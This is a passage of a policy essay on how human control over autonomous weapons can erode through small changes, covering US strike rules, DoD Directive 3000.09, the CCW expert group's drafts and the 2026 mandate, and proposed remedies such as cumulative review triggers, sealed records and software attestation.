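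Presidents changed where the 2013 rules applied, largely by relabelling places. The rules applied only outside "areas of active hostilities", which Just Security describes as a policy concept and not a legal term. In 2016, Obama's government gave this label to the Libyan city of Surt after Libya's prime minister asked for help against Islamic State. Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8* quotes a report that the Pentagon carried out 420 strikes there in the following months. In 2017, Trump's government gave southern Somalia the same label for 180 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Neither decision changed the wording of the 2013 rules or required anyone to breach them.

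The 2022 policy then narrowed the exempt area to Iraq and Syria, but Just Security's *What the White House Use of Force Policy Means* expected this to make little difference in Somalia. US forces described many of their strikes there as defending Somali troops, and the policy didn't cover such strikes. A tighter rule may therefore change little in practice.

The 2025 change was large and made openly. The White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026) records that Trump restored the older rules on 30 January, ten days after taking office. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, confirmed on social media that commanders had more freedom, and *Trump's Challenges to the Law of War* (Gift, 2025) quotes him telling generals that "we don't fight with stupid rules of engagement". Restrictions can therefore be lost gradually, but a president can also remove one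 at once by signing a document.

US law also requires the government to tell Congress when it changes its rules on the use of force, and the White House (2022) cited that law when it reported Biden's policy. Each notice covers one change, but members of Congress could put the notices together to see how much the rules have changed overall. This would be harder with munitions, because probably no one would treat a lower confidence threshold in a software update as a change to those rules.

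### What makes one step lead to the next

Someone could accept all four premises and still ask why a change from 30 minutes to 45 should lead to another from 45 to 67.5. Many countries have raised a motorway speed limit by 10 km/h without going on to abolish it. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh says that a slippery-slope argument is sound only if the first step makes a later, worse one more likely through some mechanism, and only if that added risk outweighs the first step's benefits.

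One of Volokh's mechanisms is lower cost. Once a city has installed street cameras that only show live pictures, adding recording or face recognition is much cheaper. Another is a change in attitudes, because people take an existing rule as evidence of what is acceptable. A third is that people tolerate small changes because opposing each one is too much trouble, as Schelling's parent finds.

The case for lower cost seems strongest for autonomous weapons, because much of the expensive work goes into sensors and software that both supervised and unsupervised versions can use. An enemy can add to the pressure by jamming more links each month. But these mechanisms don't affect every limit. They wouldn't extend a ship's missile-defence gun to a nine-hour search, for example, because an incoming missile arrives within seconds. Volokh's test doesn't refute the four premises, but it means that they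 support a forecast only for limits where someone can identify the mechanism.

Armed forces also tighten their rules, which counts against the claims that people look only at the last setting and that nobody adds up the changes. Within 24 hours of the Black Hawk shootdown, commanders had changed the rules for opening fire and added helicopter flights to everyone's daily orders. Hundreds of other corrections followed. The Patriot shootdowns also led to reforms. The drone rules of 2013 and 2022 are stronger evidence, because they followed long policy reviews rather than a single accident.

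However, these corrections depended on people knowing what had happened. After American fighters killed 26 people in allied helicopters, investigators collected 25 volumes of evidence and auditors interviewed more than 160 people. But if a munition that has lost its link destroys a van in a remote valley, there may be no investigation. Presidents could also see that drone strikes had become more frequent, and journalists reported on them, but the people with the power to reverse a series of small software changes might never learn of them.

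Another objection is that commanders themselves value control. A weapon that attacks at the wrong moment can kill friendly troops, reveal a position or start a battle that nobody is ready for. Officers spend their careers learning to direct force, and they answer for the results. They may refuse a faster weapon because they can't predict it. If so, there are often sound military reasons against loosening control as well as for it, and officers will reject some proposals on first reading.

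This is probably the main reason armies still supervise most of these weapons. But officers don't necessarily value the control that others have over them. According to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), military leaders felt that the previous White House had been too involved in approving strikes, and that the delays let targets get away. The 2025 rules moved those decisions from Washington to commanders and gave none of them to a machine. Yet the same complaint applies equally to an operator who has to approve every attack, and a commander with hundreds of munitions may come to see that operator as the cause of delay.

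Better technology can also justify a looser limit. If new sensors make fewer mistakes over 20 km² than the old ones made over 10, keeping the old limit may only prolong a battle and get more people killed. According to this objection, each change has a good reason, and the reasons can be good enough to justify the total change, which would reduce human control but leave civilians no worse off.

That can be true, but only if the improvement offsets all the loosening it is used to justify. In the earlier calculation, even much better sensors didn't bring mistaken strikes per mission at stage 3 back down to the stage 1 rate. An army can also count the same improvement twice. Suppose a new camera halves the chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target, and one office cites the test results to justify doubling the search area. Mistaken strikes are then as frequent as before. If another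 office cites the same tests a year later to justify doubling the search time, mistaken strikes become twice as frequent, even though both offices quoted the results correctly.

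## How the written rules have changed

Governments can also loosen the written rules, though some rules are easier to change than others. The US government can rewrite Directive 3000.09 alone because it applies only to US armed forces, but any of the CCW's 128 member states can block a new rule under that treaty.

### The directive in 2012 and 2023

The central standard in both versions of the directive is that the people who command or operate an autonomous weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. The standard doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander can also exercise judgment by choosing the time, area and target profile before launch.

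The Pentagon made its changes in the more detailed rules:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | Same words | None |
| Time | The weapon finishes an attack within the time its users intend, stops, or gets new input from an operator | Same | None |
| Area | Not part of that rule | The same rule covers the intended area | Tighter |
| Testing | Must "ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Must give "sufficient confidence" that it does | Looser wording |
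| Supervised defence of crewed bases and vehicles | No senior review if the weapon is on the spot | No senior review even if the weapon is elsewhere on a network | Looser |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | No senior review if the targets are objects | Looser |
| Urgent military need | A waiver can lift the senior review but not the legal review | The waiver clause no longer mentions that exception | Unclear |

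The rule on area, added in the 2023 version, covers a mistake that the 2012 rule on timing did not. For example, the invented munition might finish its search within 30 minutes but stray 3 km outside its permitted area and attack a lorry there. However, the rule only keeps the weapon within the area the commander intends and doesn't limit how large that area may be. A commander who wants a search of 22.5 km² instead of 10 km² still complies.

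The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" is partly an admission that no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle. But "sufficient" is as vague as "appropriate", and an official in a hurry may decide that less testing is enough.

The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, described one that attacks "without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 definition drops the word "human". This doesn't loosen the rules, because the Department of Defense now defines an operator as a person, which excludes computer programs.

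### Weapons that skip senior review

The 2012 directive exempted supervised weapons from senior review if they defended crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and didn't target people. The exemption covered the automatic modes of air defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis, where a delay in firing could kill the people being defended.

In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that this makes autonomous weapons much easier to use. He said a lot depends on the word "defending", and gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If the robot wandered close to enemy tanks, it could fight them without any senior official having approved the weapon.

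The exemption has conditions that make the example less extreme. An operator must supervise the cannon and be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage, and the targets must be objects, although a tank counts as an object and usually has people inside. Still, the reason for the original exemption was that sailors may die if a ship's gun fires too late. That reason applies only weakly to the robot dog, because if its cannon fires too late, the army usually loses only a robot and some supplies.

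The directive also bars commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption unless senior officials approve. Without that approval, a base commander couldn't let a gun that intercepts rockets select people outside the fence as targets, even if the software allowed it. This rule helps prevent loosening in the field because it applies to the weapon's use as well as its design. It is weaker when a commander can describe the new use as defence too.

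It isn't clear how often the senior review has stopped or changed a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through it. Either no programme had met the conditions for review in seven years, or officials had waived the review for any that had. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, the Pentagon said it couldn't comment on specific weapons.

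Pentagon officials presented the 2023 version as a modest revision. Michael Horowitz, then in charge of the policy, called it "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. He attributed the timing to the requirement that the department reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), also emphasised the duties that stayed the same.

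Outside experts mostly agreed that the new version made approval easier to get. The old directive required a review without explaining how to start one. The new one has a flowchart and a working group that prepares the paperwork. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the new directive would give programme managers a "green light", because they could now see what they had to do. Mary Wareham, who coordinated a campaign against autonomous weapons, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint".

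Clarifying a procedure doesn't in itself loosen control, because a review that stops weapons only when nobody knows whom to ask does little for human control. The 2023 version also added requirements, including compliance with the department's AI principles and a check that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to things that aren't targets. Horowitz's description is fair for the central standard, which didn't change, but less convincing for the exemptions, because some weapons that once needed three senior officials' signatures no longer do.

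### Urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any one of four senior officials asks. The directive doesn't define "urgent" or say when a waiver ends. During a long war, almost any weapon that commanders want could count as an urgent need for years.

The 2012 waiver clause explicitly kept the legal review in place. The 2023 clause allows the whole section on senior review to be waived, including the check that lawyers have finished their work, and lists no exception. But another part of the directive requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver doesn't cover that duty. On a careful reading, lawyers must still examine the weapon, though an official in a hurry could overlook this more easily than in 2012.

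The defence authorisation law for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Congress has since required notice of waivers as well. Neither rule gives the committees a veto or guarantees that the public will learn of a waiver.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September). The memorandum's general aim is to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI across intelligence and warfighting domains". In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

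The order came during a wider dispute over restrictions on military AI. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department in January to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the once obscure directive became central to the debate in Washington.

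A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Each of these could happen without any change to the sentence about "appropriate levels of human judgment". If testing were shortened, for example, operators would still have a veto but would know less about when to use it.

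An update could also make the rules tighter or clearer. Just Security urges the Pentagon to explain how far a "specific target group" extends, because a weapon limited to such a group can be exempt from senior review. Suppose scouts find a formation of tanks and a brigade sends drones to attack it, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks nearby. If they may, they could attack a tank that was never part of the formation, and the only human decision would have been the one to send the drones 20 minutes earlier.

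### The limits in the December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS, the CCW's expert group, worked from a draft that its Dutch chair revised after each round of talks. The December 2025 version covers four of the six limits:

| Limit | December 2025 draft | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | States should restrict the "duration" | How long |
| Area | States should restrict the "geographical scope" and set a "defined perimeter" | How large |
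| Targets | States should restrict the types of targets and attack only "military objects" | What counts as a military object |
| Weapons per operator | No limit | How many |
| Chance to stop an attack | Weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" destroy or disable themselves | How quickly, and whether a person needs any way to stop them |
| Lost-link behaviour | No rule | What the weapon does without contact |

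The draft also mentions the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. That matters little for a munition with one warhead, but a gun with a thousand rounds could keep firing until someone stopped it.

How the draft words its limits matters as much as the limits themselves. It prohibits some things outright, such as using an autonomous weapon when its effects can't be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. But it introduces the limits in the table with "should", as examples of how states can ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A state could leave one out and argue that it had ensured control in another way.

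The draft's definition of an autonomous weapon is stronger than it may seem. It describes one as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology, which could cover orchestration software together with the munitions it commands. Under the definition, a weapon also still counts as autonomous when a person sets the parameters of its targets.

The invented munition at stage 3 shows how much the draft would allow. It searches 22.5 km² for 67.5 minutes, so people have restricted its time and area. Its single warhead limits it to one attack. It doesn't change its own settings, and a timer could destroy it at the end of the search. The only specific measure it clearly breaks is the restriction to military objects, because it may attack any vehicle near a military position. The general prohibitions could still rule it out in a particular place, such as beside a road full of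 refugees, but that would depend on a lawyer's judgement of the circumstances.

### "Timely", "significantly" and "and/or"

"Timely" has no fixed meaning unless the draft names an event to measure it against. A command that takes a minute to work is timely for a sea mine that will stay active for a month, but useless for the invented munition, which gives its operator 20 seconds. A state could call both weapons compliant by comparing the minute with the length of the whole mission. The draft would be much harder to misread if it referred to the last moment at which a person can still prevent a mistaken strike.

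The word "significantly" limits the clause on weapons that modify their own settings, and the draft's rule on legal reviews has a similar limit. Under that rule, states should review changes to existing weapons if the changes have a "significant impact" on how the weapons identify, select and engage targets. The US directive uses "substantially" for much the same purpose. Some threshold is necessary so that lawyers don't have to review trivial changes, such as spelling corrections in a menu. But the draft doesn't state what reviewers should compare a change with. If they compare each update only with the previous version, five updates that each raise the chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target by 10 percent could all pass, although together they raise it by 61 percent.

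The "and/or" lets a self-destruct timer replace a stop command, which makes sense for weapons that can't receive signals. But it allows this for every weapon, including drones with a working radio. And because the draft has no rule on lost links, a munition that keeps searching for targets after losing contact can comply by self-destructing when its timer runs out. A state could avoid this by allowing self-destruction to replace a stop command only where no signal could reach the weapon.

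### What disappeared between July and September

The chair's draft report of July 2026 no longer contained the restriction on targets, which the ICRC described as limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC objected that the removal significantly undermined the text and wanted the restriction restored.

The December wording was less exact than that because it used "military objects" instead of the usual legal term, "military objective", which includes a civilian bus while soldiers are riding in it. One state could have read "military objects" as the ICRC did, and another could have included the bus. The July draft therefore dropped a restriction whose meaning states might have disputed, though keeping it would at least have given them a restriction to argue over.

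The July draft was stronger than the December one in at least one respect. It required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the December draft had not done in those terms. The ICRC thought the July text as a whole was a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. Government support had also grown. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70.

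The last week of talks weakened the text further. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists new suggestions from the chair on the definition, dated 31 August, the first day of the session. A revised report followed on 3 September, and the group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. The agreed text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the deal, according to the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

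Austria complained the following week about "important paragraphs deleted" and about fundamental changes that a few delegations had proposed at the last minute. The complaint appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria named no countries. Løvold (2026), who openly supports a treaty, attributes the weakening to two states in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

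The wording on human control also seems to have changed. The December draft refers to "human judgement and control". When the chair presented the adopted report, he spoke of "control and human judgment", and Turkey used the same order in its statement on the text. "Human" naturally applies to both nouns in the older phrase, but may apply only to judgment in the newer one. A state could therefore argue that software may exercise the control. Others would reply that the report as a whole assumes human control, and that the chair described the phrase as a requirement for complying with the law.

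In the United Nations transcript, Turkey also says that these references to control and judgment create no new legal standards and don't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The second point is reasonable, since hardly anyone proposes that a person should steer a munition from launch to impact. The first matters more, because if the references add nothing to existing law, they can't settle any of the disputes about what that law requires.

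Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report didn't reflect all the progress states had made, but that they could use it to start negotiations. The headline of *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026), a harsher article in the Spanish newspaper Público, describes killer robots without red lines and a text that defines the weapons but dilutes control over them.

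### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST.

Russia opposed new restrictions. It had told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Turkey had said in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. China welcomed the September report and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say what the mandate should contain.

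Løvold describes how the proposal became weaker. The original plan, which most states supported, was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Friday afternoon the plan was for a "framework protocol", though few delegates seemed to know what that was. Later versions called for a protocol, then an instrument that would presumably become a protocol, and then an instrument containing "binding and non-binding elements".

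At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still required states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

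The change of verb probably matters less than the loss of the word "protocol". In 2019 the UN General Assembly passed a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention against cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the new CCW mandate doesn't specify what kind of document the group is writing, and any state can block a binding one at the end.

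The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules.

These steps were small, but they differed from the gradual loosening of a weapon's settings because the delegates could see each new version on a screen. Those who wanted a treaty knew what they were giving up, and they accepted weaker words because they preferred a weak mandate to none.

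### A loosening, or the price of agreement?

The deletions did not loosen any rule in force, because the drafts were never binding. A commander bound by IHL in December 2025 had the same duties after the report was adopted. But the outcome is weaker than the December draft, and the loss of the target restriction is serious because no other specific measure would clearly have stopped the invented munition at stage 3.

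States had also agreed on texts before the September 2026 report. They endorsed eleven general principles on autonomous weapons in 2019, and the expert group's 2023 report, covered in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, already called for limits on types of targets, duration and geographical scope. The 2026 report goes further mainly because it contains an agreed definition and more detailed measures. Those are real gains, since states can hardly agree on how to restrict autonomous weapons without agreeing on what they are.

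The deletions therefore look mostly like concessions made to reach consensus. Russia and the United States could have blocked the report, which would have left the 2023 text as the best available. But these concessions can affect later bargaining, because negotiators in 2027 will probably compare new proposals with the September report rather than the December draft. A proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature may then look like a new demand, although it would largely restore language that was in the chair's text for months.

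If states adopt a binding protocol, the consensus rule will prevent any single government from loosening its wording, whereas a US president can order a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. A government can still leave a treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to withdraw from the ban on anti-personnel mines, but each had to announce it publicly and wait six months.

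## Ways to detect and limit the total change

Human control can shrink unnoticed if the rules are vague, people compare each change only with the last one, every change has a sound reason, and nobody adds the changes up. A remedy has to remove at least one of these conditions.

Numerical ceilings avoid the vagueness of words like "appropriate". If a rule caps searches at 60 minutes, a search of 61 minutes is a breach. The limits on scattered mines show that states can agree on such numbers. But a ceiling doesn't restrict changes below it, so an army could still lengthen its searches from 30 minutes to 60 without having to explain why.

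Comparing each requested setting with the one officials first approved counters the habit of looking only at the last setting. It adds little work, because a form that requests more search time needs only one extra column for the original setting. An officer who wants to go from 45 minutes to 67.5 would then have to justify more than doubling the original time, which takes a better argument than an increase of half. The first setting may have been a cautious guess about an untested weapon, so moving away from it isn't wrong in itself.

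### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Typically, the state's own lawyers study the design, the test results and the planned use, then approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions. No international body checks their work, and they don't have to publish it.

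Article 36 doesn't bind states that haven't joined the protocol, such as the United States and Turkey, though the US reviews its weapons under its own rules. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Turkey says that each state should review weapons according to its own obligations, and that nothing in the expert group's report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

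How well legal review limits gradual loosening depends a lot on the conditions the lawyers attach to their approval. If they approve the hypothetical munition for searches of up to 30 minutes in open country, an army that wants 45 minutes has to go back to them. The army wouldn't need a new approval if they had approved the munition simply "for use against military vehicles".

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of any new weapon, "means or method of warfare", but doesn't define "new". An update that retrains the recognition software probably needs a new review. Letting the munition search for longer usually doesn't, if the search stays within the range the lawyers examined. Lowering the confidence threshold is a less clear case, because it changes what the munition attacks without changing the program.

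The December 2025 draft called for a new review only after modifications with a "significant impact". In *Box IV* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition asked states to delete "significant", arguing that it invites permissive readings. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the day before the group adopted its report, the chair explains that the text now uses "material" throughout because terms like "substantially" are unhelpfully ambiguous. However, "material" does not seem any clearer.

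Deleting the qualifier would also have a drawback. If an army updates its munitions every week, as Russia reportedly does with the V2U, lawyers would have to review 52 versions a year and might start approving them without examining them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes tying each review to a registered state of the AI model. Officials could then at least tell whether the version in the field is the one the lawyers reviewed.

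### Ten changes and no review

Suppose reviewers call a change significant if, by itself, it more than doubles the expected number of mistaken strikes per mission. The army loosens human control over the hypothetical munition from stage 1 to stage 2 and then to stage 3, and submits each change separately.

| Illustration only: assumed values | First round: this change alone | Total since stage 1 | Second round: this change alone | Total since stage 1 |
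|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer search | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 13 |
| Larger area | × 1.5 | × 2.3 | × 1.5 | × 20 |
| Wider target profile | × 1.5 | × 3.4 | × 1.5 | × 30 |
| More munitions per operator | × 2 | × 6.8 | × 1.3 | × 39 |
| Looser lost-link behaviour | × 1.3 | × 8.8 | × 1.1 | × 42 |

None of the ten changes triggers a review, although together they make mistaken strikes 42 times as frequent. If the army had submitted each round of changes as a single package, both rounds would have triggered a review. Whether a review happens therefore depends on how the army groups the changes. Reviewers might not see most of them, because only the profile and the lost-link behaviour involve new software. Commanders can choose a longer search or a larger area, and whoever assigns the crews decides how many munitions each operator gets.

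A cumulative trigger would work better, and it would give someone the job of adding up the changes. If a new review is due once the changes since the last one have together more than tripled the rate, the first review comes after the army widens the target profile, at 3.4 times the original rate. But if the lawyers approve the new settings and the count restarts from there, the next two reviews come at 13 and 42 times the original rate, so three careful reviews could each approve roughly a tripling.

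A limit on the total change stays the same from one round to the next. If the army may never exceed five times the stage 1 rate, it has to stop in the first round, before doubling the number of munitions per operator. It could still double that number if it tightened another limit, such as the one on search area.

Such a ceiling is open to dispute because the total is an estimate. An army that tests its munition over empty fields will report fewer mistakes than one that tests it beside a builder's yard, even if both calculate correctly. Minutes and square kilometres are much harder to dispute, but ceilings of 60 minutes and 20 km² would block stage 3 and still allow stage 2, where mistaken strikes are already almost nine times as frequent as at the start. It seems best to set firm ceilings on what people can measure and use the estimated total as a trigger for review.

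### The open sea and the city

People who favour fixed limits say that only numbers can be checked, which is mostly right. An inspector with a launch record and a clock can establish whether a search lasted more than an hour, but two honest lawyers can disagree for years about what "timely" means. Some rules without numbers, such as "no new targets after contact is lost", are also fairly easy to check if the records survive.

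The main objection is that no single number suits both a patrol over empty ocean and a search in a city. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) calls this the context-dependency problem and reports that states usually find it hard to name limits in the abstract.

Published limits could also help an enemy. If every munition must stop searching after 60 minutes, a radar crew that spots one can switch off its radar and wait. This advantage is modest, since the crew may not know when the search began, whether the commander set a shorter limit, or whether a second munition is on its way. Publishing confidence thresholds or details of target profiles would be more harmful, because an enemy could use them to design disguises. A state could show those only to its own reviewers.

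A ceiling can also become the usual setting. A commander who used to choose 20 minutes may choose 60 once the form allows it, and a legal adviser who objects will hear that 60 is permitted. The law still requires the commander to judge each attack, even one below the ceiling, but the number on the form is easier to remember than that duty.

A compromise is to set different ceilings for different kinds of place. They can all be based on one standard, such as a maximum 22 percent chance, as at stage 1, that a civilian vehicle or vessel resembling a target will enter the area during the search. Under the arrival formula, the product of area, time and arrival rate must then be at most 0.25.

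| Illustration only: assumed values | Open sea | Countryside | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per km² per hour | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Most area × time allowed (km² × hours) | 2,500 | 5 | 0.125 |
| For example | 250 km² for 10 hours | 10 km² for 30 minutes | 1 km² for 7.5 minutes |

Even the town's ceiling may be too high, because the calculation leaves out everyone who was already there when the search began. A state could reasonably set the ceiling for towns at zero.

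Bruun gives some reason to think negotiators could work this way. In January 2024, SIPRI convened military lawyers and policy advisers from six continents, along with experts from outside government, to discuss variations of two fictional loitering munitions, one for attacking armour and one for attacking people. The concrete cases helped them get past the context problem. They still disagreed about which targets and surroundings were acceptable, so the method would improve arguments about the numbers but might not produce agreement.

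The compromise also makes it possible to loosen control by relabeling the place. US presidents did this when they declared parts of Libya and Somalia "areas of active hostilities". An army could decide that a half-evacuated town counts as countryside. To make this harder, the rule could require that someone other than the commander who wants the attack classify the place, and that the stricter ceiling apply in case of doubt.

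### Exceptions that expire

Expiry dates can keep a change from outlasting the reason for it, since even a sound reason may no longer apply six months later. If an army lets munitions keep searching after they lose contact with their operators because of heavy jamming, the permission could last 180 days. After that, the munitions would go back to breaking off when they lose contact, unless someone shows that the jamming continues. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to end the looser setting to those who want to keep it.

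However, renewal can become a formality. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. A wartime exception would probably be harder to extend indefinitely if each renewal required new evidence and a more senior signature than the last, or if the rule capped the number of renewals.

An expiry date can also apply to a single flight. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that a drone that is out of contact should lose its authority for the mission when it reaches limits set in the mission plan. The paper's example is a fictional search and rescue drone, which could stop early more safely than a munition with a warhead.

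### Giving someone the job of adding up

Measuring the total change requires a record of each step. A useful record would include every change of setting, who made it and why. For every attack, it would also include the settings in force, the time of the last human judgement and whether the link was working. SIPRI's Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac also treat the ability to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to people as a condition of lawful use.

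The December draft from the GGE on LAWS would require states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL. This is only a partial safeguard, because an investigation begins with an incident, and a year of small changes may not produce one that anybody notices.

Regular reports could show a legislature the total change without waiting for an incident. The US Congress already receives notice when the Pentagon changes Directive 3000.09 or waives a senior review, but each notice covers one event. An annual report could list each autonomous weapon's settings at first approval, a year ago and now, in a classified annex if necessary. Legislators could then use their control of funding to limit the total change.

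Elected officials who review the total change would still depend on figures from the armed forces, and few of them have time to study confidence thresholds. They might also approve the change. Human control would then have shrunk because they decided it should, which is at least better than it shrinking because nobody checked.

### A setting nobody can see from outside

A rival state can't demand an army's files the way that army's own legislature can. Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI systems have no equivalent yet, and that methods for interpreting neural networks don't provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

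A munition that must stop searching after 30 minutes looks exactly like one that may search for two hours. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, adds that even if an army let inspectors read the control software, it could upload a different version soon after they left. For the same reason, he considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a remotely controlled weapon couldn't attack by itself.

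Some limits leave evidence that outsiders can observe. An enemy who sees a munition launched at noon and hit a lorry at two o'clock knows that it flew for two hours, but not when a person last checked the area. Altmann suggests other clues, such as reactions too fast for a human or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could control. Lowering a threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 would leave no comparable evidence.

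### Sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose checking attacks afterwards. Their scheme works like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and who was responsible. The army keeps this record.
2. Software turns the record into a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
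3. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash and the time of the command. A second box on the weapon stores the time it fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes. Later they ask for some of the original records and check that they match.

If the weapon fired before the operator's command, the command can't have caused the attack. Inspectors could pick attacks at random or ask about suspicious ones. Altmann expects inspectors to wait months after an attack, though probably not much more than a year, so that the records no longer help the enemy. He thinks the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks.

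The scheme was meant for a treaty that bans most autonomous weapons, so its records mainly show whether a person chose the target. If a treaty allowed these weapons within limits, the army would also have to seal the settings with a hash before each launch. If it then changed "67.5 minutes" to "30 minutes" in the file after a disaster, the hash would no longer match.

During a war, this scheme would give outsiders only codes and times, from which they could learn how often a unit attacked but not what it attacked or with which settings. The army's own investigators could open the full record the next morning, so they might discover a loosening of control long before anyone abroad did.

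A hash also proves only that nobody changed the record later, not that the record was true to begin with, that the operator understood the picture, or that the army had registered all its weapons. The biggest gap arises when the link is lost. Altmann proposes that weapons that destroy themselves when they attack send their data to the control station just before impact, but a jammed munition can't do that. At stage 3, the least supervised strikes would therefore leave the least evidence. The sealed settings would show what the munition was allowed to do, but not why it attacked a particular van.

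Recent work on ordinary AI agents supports the use of a separate box. *Hearsay* (2026), which grades the logs these agents produce, doesn't count a log as tamper-evident if only the system that wrote it has signed it. An outsider needs something to compare it with, such as a second writer's record. By that standard, a log written and signed only by an army wouldn't count as tamper-evident.

### Checking the software as it runs

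Newer methods are meant to establish what a machine is running at a given moment. In remote attestation, a device measures its own software and sends the signed result to a checker. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) tests this with real control hardware connected to a driving simulator. The result is useful only if it arrives before the vehicle has to act and is still recent enough to trust. Attestation could show an army that a munition was launched with approved software, and with approved settings if the measurement included them. But the army could not get a new result forty minutes later if the link were jammed.

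*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers secure devices attached to AI chips, mainly in data centres, and suggests that engineers might adapt them for drones. If the devices only verify compliance, a state could switch off the verification and break its commitment at any moment, though its rival would see the signal stop. The arrangement could hold if both sides want it and each can respond in kind, but those conditions would be hard to meet between two armies already at war.

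Cryptographers can also prove that a particular AI model produced a particular output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which such a proof took 803 seconds for a language model with 13 billion parameters. A munition's recognition software can be far smaller, and the army could compute the proof after the attack. The proof would confirm which model made the decision but would not show whether the decision was right.

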